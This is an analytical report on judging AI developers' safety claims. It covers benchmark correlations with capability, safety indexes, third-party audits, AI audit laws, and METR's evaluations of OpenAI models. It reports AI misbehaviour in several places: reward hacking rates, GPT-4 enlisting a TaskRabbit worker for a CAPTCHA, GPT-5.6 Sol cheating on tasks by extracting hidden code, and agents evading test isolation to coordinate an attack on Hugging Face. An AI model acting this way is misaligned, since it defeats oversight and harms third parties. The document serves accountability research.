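| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| BBQ, answer given in the text | Correct answers about people from different groups | 76.8% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 33.2% |
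| GCG | Resistance to attack strings found with gradients | −28.4% |
| BBQ, answer not given | Refusal to guess from stereotypes | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical choices in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology section | Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the benchmarks mostly track general ability, and find that a benchmark's description is a poor guide to whether it does. Among tests of resistance to misleading inputs, the correlation with general ability ranged from 81.5% for an older set of trick questions to −42.8% for one kind of jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's safety training.

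One of the paper's examples is calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. But on the Brier score, a common measure where lower is better, the first gets 0.24 on yes-or-no questions and the second 0.09, because the measure also rewards accuracy. A developer could present that drop as progress in honesty about uncertainty, although only accuracy has improved. Across chat models, Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration alone.

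The paper recommends that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capabilities, and that developers claim a safety improvement only if safety has improved more than general capabilities have. It also calls alignment theory, the practice of reasoning from long-term risks to research problems, a counterproductive guide for research. The correlations don't establish this, because they show only that existing benchmarks fail to isolate what the theorists care about, which may be a fault of the benchmarks.

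A benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with general capability. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better for its users, however the developer achieved it. Ren and colleagues expect such properties to improve as models grow, and argue that safety researchers should therefore work on other problems, but a buyer may still want to know the score. The correlations also come from models of very different ability, so two equally capable models may differ a good deal on the same test. Researchers can also compare one model's scores before and after applying a safety technique. But when the correlation is high, a new model's higher score is not evidence that the developer worked on safety.

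A low correlation proves even less, since a test that assigned scores at random would have a correlation near zero. A strong negative correlation also needs careful interpretation, because a weak model does well on the biological weapons test by knowing little about biology, without any safety work.

These percentages all describe 2024 models, and Ren and colleagues advise repeating the analysis as training methods change. Some later evidence suggests that leading models can differ widely in safety. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from the company Gray Swan on reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reward-hacked in 0.8% of cases, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. But Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best against prompt injection,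 in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads.

These gaps neither replicate nor refute the 2024 analysis, because the report gives no correlation with capability and the models are not equally capable. Gray Swan says it funds its own public evaluations and controls the findings. It is also releasing 12 benchmarks developed with Nvidia, whose model did worst on prompt injection. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) adds that gains in safety can reduce accuracy, which would not happen if safety always came with greater ability.

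### Four checks on the developer

The most direct evidence of investment would be how many people and how much computing power a developer devotes to safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) asked companies how many full-time technical staff worked on safety research. Five of the nine companies answered the survey, but only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team that works on immediate product safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams without giving their sizes.

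Spending figures are no more helpful. Anthropic's October 2026 IPO filing shows $8.95 billion in computing and infrastructure costs for the first half of the year, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). That total alone doesn't show how much went on safety. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its foundation had initially committed $25 billion to health and to technical work on "AI resilience", but did not say in its answer how the money would be divided between them.

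Even a safety headcount is hard to interpret without the total technical headcount. If a developer's safety staff grows from 50 to 100 while its technical staff grows from 500 to 2,000, the safety team has doubled but its share of technical staff has fallen from 10% to 5%. A useful disclosure would give this share over several years and define what counts as safety work, since Ren and colleagues found that work is often labeled as safety because of the team that does it.

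The second check is whether an audit led to changes. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI estimated how dangerous it could become if someone fine-tuned it for harm. Outside assessors reviewed the method over several weeks. OpenAI reports in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it changed the procedure in response, recorded which recommendations it had adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting the others. An outsider can go through such a list item by item, which makes it much better evidence than a statement that the company "worked with experts". But these changes improved the test, which does not by itself make the model safer.

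A model can also change between the final safety tests and release. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after those tests. It chose the survey answer for companies that had described all such changes in the model's documentation, but added that the summary for 3.1 Pro had not mentioned them. It said its full report on the earlier 3.0 Pro did provide this detail.

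Readers can also check whether a developer publishes results that embarrass it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both told the Future of Life Institute that they have the final say over what appears in the documents they publish with new models, including summaries of outsiders' findings. Contract terms that OpenAI has published require assessors to get written approval before publishing findings on an unreleased model. These controls don't show that OpenAI removes bad results, and METR said that OpenAI's review of one of its reports had not led METR to change its conclusions or tone. But because developers can leave out bad results, including them counts in a developer's favour, and readers can infer little from their absence.

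According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), the first risk listed in the prospectus is that Anthropic's models have behaved in misaligned ways and may do so again. Anthropic also estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. Such statements deserve more weight than a blog post because a company selling shares in the US can be legally liable for misleading investors. But the same liability encourages companies to list every risk they can think of.

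Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that Anthropic plays down in the filing both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wants investors to see it as a normal business. If he is right, a developer may exaggerate its safety work to the public and understate it to shareholders, so readers should compare the two accounts. Anthropic also discloses in the filing that it delayed training a powerful model over security concerns. A delay is stronger evidence of commitment than a promise because it requires a sacrifice, although outsiders have only the company's word for the reason.

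The last check is whether the developer keeps its promises. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Some now make pausing depend on what competitors do. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), this suggests that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it with a durable one.

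A developer may have a good reason to abandon such a pledge, since pausing alone could hand the lead to a less careful rival. Anyone who trusted the developer because of the pledge should still trust it less afterward. To notice the change, they need a dated copy of the original wording, including its conditions. They should also ask how much of a published policy is in force. Anthropic and Meta told the Future of Life Institute that they had "substantially implemented" their safety frameworks. Companies that chose this answer were asked to name the unfinished parts, but neither company's printed response named any.

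### What the two main indexes can show

Few readers have time to check every developer this way, so they may turn to an index. For the Summer 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute gave seven outside experts evidence on nine companies, covering 37 indicators in six areas. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got higher than a D+ for its preparations against existential risk.

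The index is good evidence of what companies have published and promised, and it tracks changes between editions. It is much weaker evidence of investment. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. It also has difficulty telling a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. The four companies that did not answer the survey took the bottom four places, which could reflect either poor practices or limited disclosure.

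The grades depend on several judgements. Each reviewer decided how to weigh the indicators, and some did not grade every area. One indicator records whether the company answered the institute's own survey. Another records whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe, so a company can lose marks for disagreeing about policy. The grades for current harms also draw on safety benchmarks, so the question that Ren and colleagues raised applies there too.

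Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, close to the 2023 average of 37, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle. Companies disclosed less about their training data, their computing resources and what happens after release.

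Part of the fall may have happened because the researchers added new indicators, made some existing ones stricter and included companies they had not scored before. A high score shows that a company is open about its models, which gives outsiders more to check, but the models may still be unsafe. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) discloses in a note that Kevin Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised all scores, and that a colleague independently reviewed his contributions.

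### The developers' reply

Developers can fairly reply that they arrange most of this testing voluntarily. OpenAI says it gives assessors early versions of its models, sometimes with safeguards removed or with access to the model's written reasoning, which can reveal scheming that the model's answers would not. It has to secure that access, and it offers every assessor payment or free use of its models. It may then end up publishing a fault that a less open competitor never has to explain. If critics call every such disclosure safety-washing, developers have less reason to make more of them.

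The signalling example supports this reply. If critics dismissed all audits and the label's value fell from 10 to 1, even the careful developer would refuse an audit that costs it 2. The public would then lose the good audits as well as the bad ones.

The argument about cost is weaker for the largest companies. Koivula and Tlaie's proposed industry fund would take an estimated $10 million to $50 million from each leading company, while Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in half a year. Delay and embarrassment probably matter more to these companies than the money, and a developer with the final say over publication has already limited the embarrassment. The reply is therefore strongest when the developer gave up that control, or published a serious fault it could have kept quiet about. Critics who want more such disclosures should give the developer credit for disclosing the fault,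 even while they criticise the fault itself.

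## Whether the audit replaced other scrutiny

An honest audit of an AI system can still leave the public worse protected if regulators, journalists and buyers then stop examining the system. Casper and colleagues claim that weak audits create unjustified trust and that this trust prevents other scrutiny. Critics of AI audits often repeat both claims, but few have tested them.

### What would count as evidence

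To test the claim about trust, researchers could describe the same AI system to two randomly assigned groups, tell one that it had passed a thin audit and the other that it had passed a thorough one, and ask everyone how likely the system was to be safe. In the earlier example, a pass should raise a buyer's confidence from 70% to 71% if the audit catches 10% of unsafe systems, and to 92% if it catches 80%. If both groups answered 85%, the thin-audit group would trust the system 14 points too much and the thorough-audit group 7 points too little. A study that only compares a label with no label can show that labels raise trust, but not whether the extra trust is false.

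The claim that an audit replaced other scrutiny is harder to test, because it depends on what people would have done without the audit. Good evidence would come from comparing similar systems with and without audits and counting the inspections, press investigations and lawsuits that followed. A law that lets a certified company skip an inspection would be weaker but still useful evidence, as would a regulator's record of closing a case because an audit existed.

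Some arithmetic shows how much lost scrutiny it takes to cancel out an audit's benefit. Suppose an outside investigation would find a serious fault 50% of the time, and an audit finds it 10% of the time. If both take place and their mistakes are independent, they find the fault 55% of the time. If the audit's pass persuades everyone to drop the investigation, the chance falls to 10%. In general, for an audit with detection power *d* and an investigation with detection power *i*, the audit does net harm to detection once the share of investigations dropped after a pass exceeds:

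*d*(1 − *i*) / (*i*(1 − *d*))

| Audit's detection power | Share of investigations that can be dropped before the audit does net harm |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 11% |
| 40% | 67% |
| 50% or more | All of them |

A weak audit does harm even if it deters only a few investigators. But if an audit is at least as good as the investigation it replaces, it never lowers the chance of finding the fault.

### Experiments on certification labels

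For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed a census-representative sample of 302. A label raised people's trust in AI systems and their willingness to use them. The effect was larger in high-stakes uses, where false trust would do the most damage. The interviews suggested that labels could ease worries about privacy and data protection, but did less for worries about how well the system worked.

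The survey compared AI systems with and without a label, so it doesn't show whether people would have reacted differently to a weaker certificate.

Other studies have found that labels affect trust less or not at all. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a paper on automated investment advice, calls the evidence on labels mixed. Two of the studies it reviews, from 2008 and 2024, found no effect on trust, though participants in the 2008 study may not have known or understood the label. A 2020 study found that labels raised trust in systems that seemed less trustworthy but added nothing once a system seemed trustworthy enough. That fits the earlier calculation, in which people who doubted a system had the most room to gain false trust.

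The subtitle of the robo-advisor study asks whether formal verification (a mathematical proof that software meets its specification) is irrelevant to the trust users report yet decisive for how they invest. Researchers who only ask people how much they trust a system could miss an effect of verification on how those people invest. If strong evidence leaves people's trust unchanged, they may be poor judges of an audit's quality, but a label that doesn't raise anyone's trust also can't create false trust.

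Many of the people interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) wanted labels to come from a central authority, and one objected to letting anyone make up their own. Another worried that technical measures on a label would overwhelm ordinary users or fail to interest them. People who judge a label by its issuer instead of its technical measures will be misled when a respected organisation does a thin audit, and may ignore good work by an unknown one.

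A label can raise trust in some settings, but it remains unproven that audits raise trust regardless of their quality. These studies mostly concern end users. Regulators and corporate buyers might read an audit report more carefully if they have time.

### Voluntary action and support for regulation

The closest experimental evidence on whether audits replace other scrutiny comes from environmental policy. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2017) reports experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials, the groups that often demand environmental rules. Learning about relatively modest voluntary environmental programmes run by companies made all three groups less likely to seek much stricter government rules.

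The effect appeared only when nearly all companies in an industry had joined. A single company's promise did not produce it, perhaps because people still saw a need to regulate the others. The experiments included activists and officials, whose loss of interest is more likely to stop a rule than a shift in general opinion is.

Malhotra and colleagues studied voluntary environmental programmes, not AI or audits. Companies in such programmes promise to change what they do, while an audit only checks what a company does. The experiments measured people's stated support for regulation after they read about a programme, not whether any government dropped a bill. A fall in support can also be reasonable, since a law may not be worth passing if a voluntary programme achieves most of what the law would.

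Corporate action can also increase support for regulation. When companies change their practices, people may notice a problem they had overlooked and conclude that it needs a law. There is some evidence that this happens, depending on people's politics. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* presents a theoretical model in which the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. A two-year delay may be tolerable in a slow-moving industry, but in AI it could cover several generations of models.

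Together, these results make it plausible that industry-wide auditing would weaken demand for AI regulation, but nobody has measured the effect.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled many of its breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received its implants before they left the market in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit*.

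Under European law, PIP could sell its implants without approval from a government agency, but it had to hire a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to check medical devices against EU rules. It chose TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company. TÜV Rheinland's certificate allowed PIP to put the CE mark on its implants and sell them throughout the EU. National authorities could still inspect the factory, but they relied on the certificate to decide what could go on sale.

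TÜV has maintained that its task was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants themselves (Medical Xpress, *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare*, 2015). The EU's Court of Justice recorded that TÜV made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. TÜV did not look at PIP's business records or have any implants tested. A woman who saw the CE mark could easily have assumed that someone had checked what was inside the implants.

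The courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV should have done more:

- In 2013, a commercial court in Toulon found TÜV liable and ordered it to pay about $3,300 to each woman in the case. An appeal court overturned this in 2015.
- In 2017, the Court of Justice held that notified bodies have no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records. But a notified body that sees evidence of a possible breach must take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2017) points out that the court left liability to national courts, which apply different rules.
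- In 2018, France's highest civil court sided with the women. The inspectors had said that they checked PIP's records of raw materials. According to the law firm Jones Day (2019), the court held that they should therefore have investigated further. They might then have found that PIP was buying far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold.
- In 2021, the Paris Court of Appeal dismissed the claims of many women, including all those who had received implants before September 2006, as TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021) describes. Other appeal courts reached very different decisions that year, and the cases were back before the highest court in 2023.

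A final ruling in the separate criminal case against PIP's executives recognised TÜV as a victim of the fraud, according to Informa Pharma Intelligence's *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings* (2018). Both findings can be true, because PIP could deceive a certifier that also failed to follow up on what it saw.

The case is good evidence that a certificate can stand in for a government check, because the law was designed that way. Regulators made a similar choice when they wrote credit ratings into their rules. The case is weaker evidence that the certificate made officials complacent. French inspectors found the unapproved gel when they visited the factory in 2010, but nobody knows whether they would have gone sooner if TÜV had not been involved.

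The gel purchases are the most useful detail for AI audits. Comparing them with implant sales would have required only invoices and sales figures, not a laboratory. This is a form of outside-the-box access, and it is harder for a company to prepare for than an announced visit. An AI auditor could similarly compare a developer's records of computing use with the safety tests the developer says it ran.

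### Gender Shades and its follow-up

*Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru's audit of face-analysis services, is the best counterexample to the idea that weak access leads to less scrutiny. The researchers collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries and used services from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii to classify each face as male or female. The services misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men and up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

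Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing*, a study of what the first audit had changed. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out. All three companies in the first audit had released new versions within seven months of it.

| Company | Errors on darker-skinned women, first audit | Errors on darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
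| --- | --- | --- |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |

The companies named in the first audit did better in the second than the two it had not named, Amazon and Kairos, which suggests that publicity made a difference. The comparison is not a controlled experiment, since nobody chose the companies at random and there are no earlier figures for either Amazon or Kairos. The second test also used the same photographs as the first, so companies may have improved more on this kind of portrait than on the faces their customers upload.

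Scrutiny also increased, and there is no sign that the audit led anyone to look less closely. Amazon publicly disputed the audit's results, and dozens of AI researchers signed a letter defending it. Buolamwini testified to a committee of the US House of Representatives in May 2019. That December, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its own tests of 189 face-recognition algorithms for demographic differences. Gender Shades was only one cause of this scrutiny. In 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union had also reported that Amazon's software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police photographs.

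### Why the two cases turned out differently

Depth of access does not explain the difference. TÜV's inspectors could walk around PIP's factory and see its records, while Buolamwini and Gebru had only the access any customer could get.

The most obvious difference is that Gender Shades reported a failure and TÜV issued a pass. A failure gives journalists and regulators a reason to investigate, and companies have no reason to advertise it. If Buolamwini and Gebru had found equal error rates, the companies might well have used the study to show that their products were fair, although it tested only one task on one kind of photograph. So Gender Shades does not show that an independent black-box audit is safe from misuse when the system passes.

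The results also had different legal effects. PIP needed a certificate to sell its implants in Europe, and once it had one, nobody else had to approve them. The Gender Shades result carried no legal benefit, so IBM could not use it to avoid an inspection.

It also mattered who controlled the audit. PIP chose and paid its certifier and knew when the inspectors were coming. The companies in Gender Shades did not choose the researchers or set the scope, and they could not veto publication. The researchers named each company beside its error rates. Other people could check the findings by querying the same services, but nobody outside PIP and TÜV could repeat the factory visits.

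Two cases that differ in so many ways can't show which of these features mattered most. The legal effect is probably the easiest for a government to change, because it depends on the wording of a law rather than on how readers react.

### What the new laws let an audit do

An audit replaces government scrutiny when a law gives the audited company something in return, such as an exemption, a lighter inspection or a defence in court. Readers can look for such a clause in the rules that now call for audits of frontier AI.

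| Measure | Does it require an audit? | Who gets the findings? | Effect on government scrutiny |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House Accord | Companies promise one, with no penalty for breaking the promise | A committee of the company's board | No legal effect, but may weaken demand for a law |
| California SB 813 | No | No rule on publication | Replaces nothing, but an audit can count as evidence in court |
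| California AB 1405 | No; it regulates auditors | The audited company | Adds some oversight of auditors |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | The public and the state, with redactions | Adds to it, unless an equivalent federal regime takes over |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes for companies that sign, with exceptions | The EU's AI Office | Adds to it, but may narrow what the AI Office checks |

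#### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. Each company promises four layers of control: technical safeguards, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports.

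Under the White House's AI accord, an external auditor is to assess whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The company decides what its controls are intended to do, so an auditor could give a good report on controls that were too weak to begin with. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord appoints no common auditor and sets no single testing method. The accord's published commitments do not include making the auditor's findings public.

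The accord does not legally replace other scrutiny, since it repeals no rule and exempts nobody from one. Its political effect is harder to judge. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". Before any auditor had reported under the accord, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the commitments "should give people more confidence" that the technology will work as intended.

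The accord also nearly meets the condition under which Malhotra and colleagues found that voluntary programmes reduce demand for regulation, because most of the leading US developers joined. The signatories left room for a law, writing that it "may make sense to codify these steps". If Congress does so, the commitments will have led to more government scrutiny, but they will have replaced that scrutiny if they become the reason not to legislate.

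#### California

California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. A state agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria. The office of the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary, and the law expressly does not require developers to hire one of these organisations.

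An early draft of the bill would have given audits much more weight. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the draft created a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care for a developer if an approved private body had certified its model before the model hurt someone or damaged property. A court would have assumed that the developer was careful unless the injured person proved otherwise. The certificate, whether weak or strong, would have partly replaced the court's own examination of the developer's conduct.

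Legislators dropped that clause. Under the final text, published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit performed to an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm from AI. This is a much better rule, because the injured person can argue that the audit was superficial. But the wording refers to an audit having taken place, and a developer may try to impress a jury with that alone. The injured person's lawyer would need to ask what access the auditor had.

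SB 813 requires the designated organisations to report each year on their methods, funding and governance, with some redactions allowed. It does not require them to report what they found. They may accept payment at market rates from the companies they assess, as long as the amount does not depend on the result.

AB 1405, signed the same day, regulates auditors. From January 2029, only auditors on a state register may sell or conduct audits of the internal controls that companies need to comply with California's AI laws. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor may not assess its own work, and nobody may audit a subject for which they had material responsibility at the company in the previous 12 months. The auditor's report must describe any important gaps in the evidence or access, which readers need to know to estimate detection power.

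The weakness is that the auditor doesn't have to give this report to anyone but the audited company, so the public may see only the company's summary. Auditors must display their state registration number in advertisements. The state's website has to say that registration is not an endorsement, but a customer who sees only the advertisement may take the number as a seal of approval. If people judge labels by their issuer, the number could create false trust in the auditor as well as the system.

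#### Illinois

Illinois went further with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed on 7 July 2026. It is the first US state law to require frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The requirement begins in January 2028 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

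The act provides for an independent auditor with access to all necessary materials, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). In the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that passed its first chamber, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with its duties, chiefly to publish a safety framework and follow it. The auditor also assesses internal controls and must see unredacted copies of everything the developer publishes under the act. But the developer can insist that the auditor work on site and can restrict note-taking.

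This is an audit of the company's compliance and does not require new tests of its models. A developer that faithfully follows a modest framework could get an excellent report. Anyone who took that report as a finding that the model is safe would be making the same mistake as a patient who thought TÜV had tested her implants.

The developer must publish the report within 30 days, with redactions for trade secrets, security and similar reasons, and must describe what kind of material it removed and why. The bill also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This could let the state act against a developer that exaggerates what an audit found, unless the developer's statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

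The audit adds to government scrutiny because nothing in these provisions protects an audited company from enforcement. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. No one else can enforce the act, so government scrutiny depends largely on whether that office does more than read the auditors' reports. Published audits have achieved little under New York City's hiring law, where officials rarely check.

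A federal regime could eventually replace the Illinois one. The bill lets a developer comply with a designated federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, but only if that document requires independent audits and incident reporting at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. The White House Accord does not appear to qualify because its commitments don't include incident reporting. A stronger candidate is the Great American AI Act, a draft by two members of Congress. According to DLA Piper, it would have the federal government license and supervise the auditors that large developers hire.

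#### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable ones. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Under that chapter, a developer must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk the developer has identified, in addition to its own tests. The developer can skip outside evaluation if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also skip outside evaluation if it searched early for suitable evaluators and found none, but it must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Developers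 could use this second exception often because there are so few qualified evaluators.

External evaluation under the Code doesn't replace scrutiny by the regulator. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the models covered by the Code, can demand access to a model and evaluate it. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers.

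But the Commission also says in its guidelines that it will focus enforcement for companies that sign the Code on whether they keep to it. This is a sensible way to use a small staff, and it gives companies a reason to sign. It also means that enforcement could miss what the Code leaves out. If the AI Office accepts a developer's claim that it found no suitable evaluator for a risk, and the Office runs no tests of its own, nobody outside the company will have tested the model for that risk.

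## A worked case: outside assessors at frontier AI companies, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, OpenAI has given outsiders very different kinds of access, from early test versions of a model to desks in its offices. Five of these engagements show how the checks work in practice for access, independence, scope, public claims and effect on other scrutiny. METR took part in all five, as ARC Evals in the first, so a blind spot in its methods could affect them all.

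### ARC Evals and GPT-4, 2023

ARC Evals, then a team within the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, tested early versions of GPT-4 to see whether they could acquire resources and copy themselves to new computers without human help. It concluded that they could not. The team was unable to fine-tune the model, and it did not test the version that OpenAI released in March 2023. A model can gain abilities between an early version and the final one, so the result was weak evidence about the released version.

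In the most famous episode from these tests, GPT-4 got a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to help it with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. An ARC employee supervised the exchange and copied the model's messages into the chat by hand, so anyone who thought GPT-4 had hired help by itself overestimated the model.

OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of early model versions since the launch of GPT-4. But METR did its early work under a nondisclosure agreement and said it lacked the access for a proper evaluation. It also had to correct a belief that it officially oversaw all the leading AI companies and would tell the public about anything really concerning. This was a clear case of false trust, though nobody knows how many people held the belief. METR corrected it only after it had spread. In its later reports, METR put this kind of warning beside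 the findings.

### The review of gpt-oss, October 2025

METR's review of gpt-oss examined only how well OpenAI had estimated the danger if someone fine-tuned the model for harm. METR received a draft of OpenAI's paper on the method, a description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from a trial run on a different model, o4-mini. It then met OpenAI's researchers to ask questions. This was outside-the-box access, and METR was reviewing experiments that OpenAI had run. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

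OpenAI also required recommendations to concern catastrophic risk, deal with better tests or better ways of drawing out dangerous abilities, and be possible to implement within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of the 17. METR's table lists eight, apparently because METR considers one urgent recommendation only partly addressed.

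That recommendation asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as "High" capability, one of the danger thresholds in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI replied that it had internal thresholds for biological and chemical risks, fixed in advance, but it did not share them or its reasons for choosing them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a model that OpenAI placed below the threshold was far below it or just below it. A reader who saw only "nine of 17 adopted" would not know that OpenAI had kept these thresholds private.

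OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post and asked for one material change. METR had referred to differences between the published paper and the earlier draft, and OpenAI considers drafts confidential. METR removed the reference and disclosed the removal in a footnote, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

### The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026

When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it could query the final model and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. It could also read the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk. This is black-box access with some useful additions. METR's summary does not give the length of the evaluation.

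METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task (judged by how long a skilled person would need) that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts:

| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
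| --- | --- | --- |
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR said that none of these figures was a robust measurement. If it had published only the first, readers would have seen a precise-looking number without knowing that treating cheating differently raises it more than twentyfold.

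METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. It based this conclusion partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. These grounds are sensible but less independent than METR's own measurements would have been.

OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's post on the evaluation. METR understood informally that the teams would check only for confidential material, but it told readers that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. It also warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

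METR also warned that a traditional evaluation before release could not establish whether a company's models were simply getting better at evading its monitoring, because that requires deep access to internal systems. This warning became relevant within weeks. In July, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves using software tools) attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. About 5% of those agents ran on Sol. Nearly all the others ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and that the June evaluation had not covered.

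### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, August 2026

Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, went to OpenAI's offices to find out how the agents had behaved. They expected to spend two days there but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice to answer questions and fill gaps in the data. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

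The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had worked out a way to communicate during a cybersecurity test that was supposed to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test would score them. The investigators worked from more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

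This was far more than METR had received in June, but it fell short of METR's own standard for such inquiries. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. The investigators could not run the research model, which OpenAI had withdrawn from research use after the incident. They also had to request data instead of searching OpenAI's systems themselves, and their scope did not include how training had produced the behaviour.

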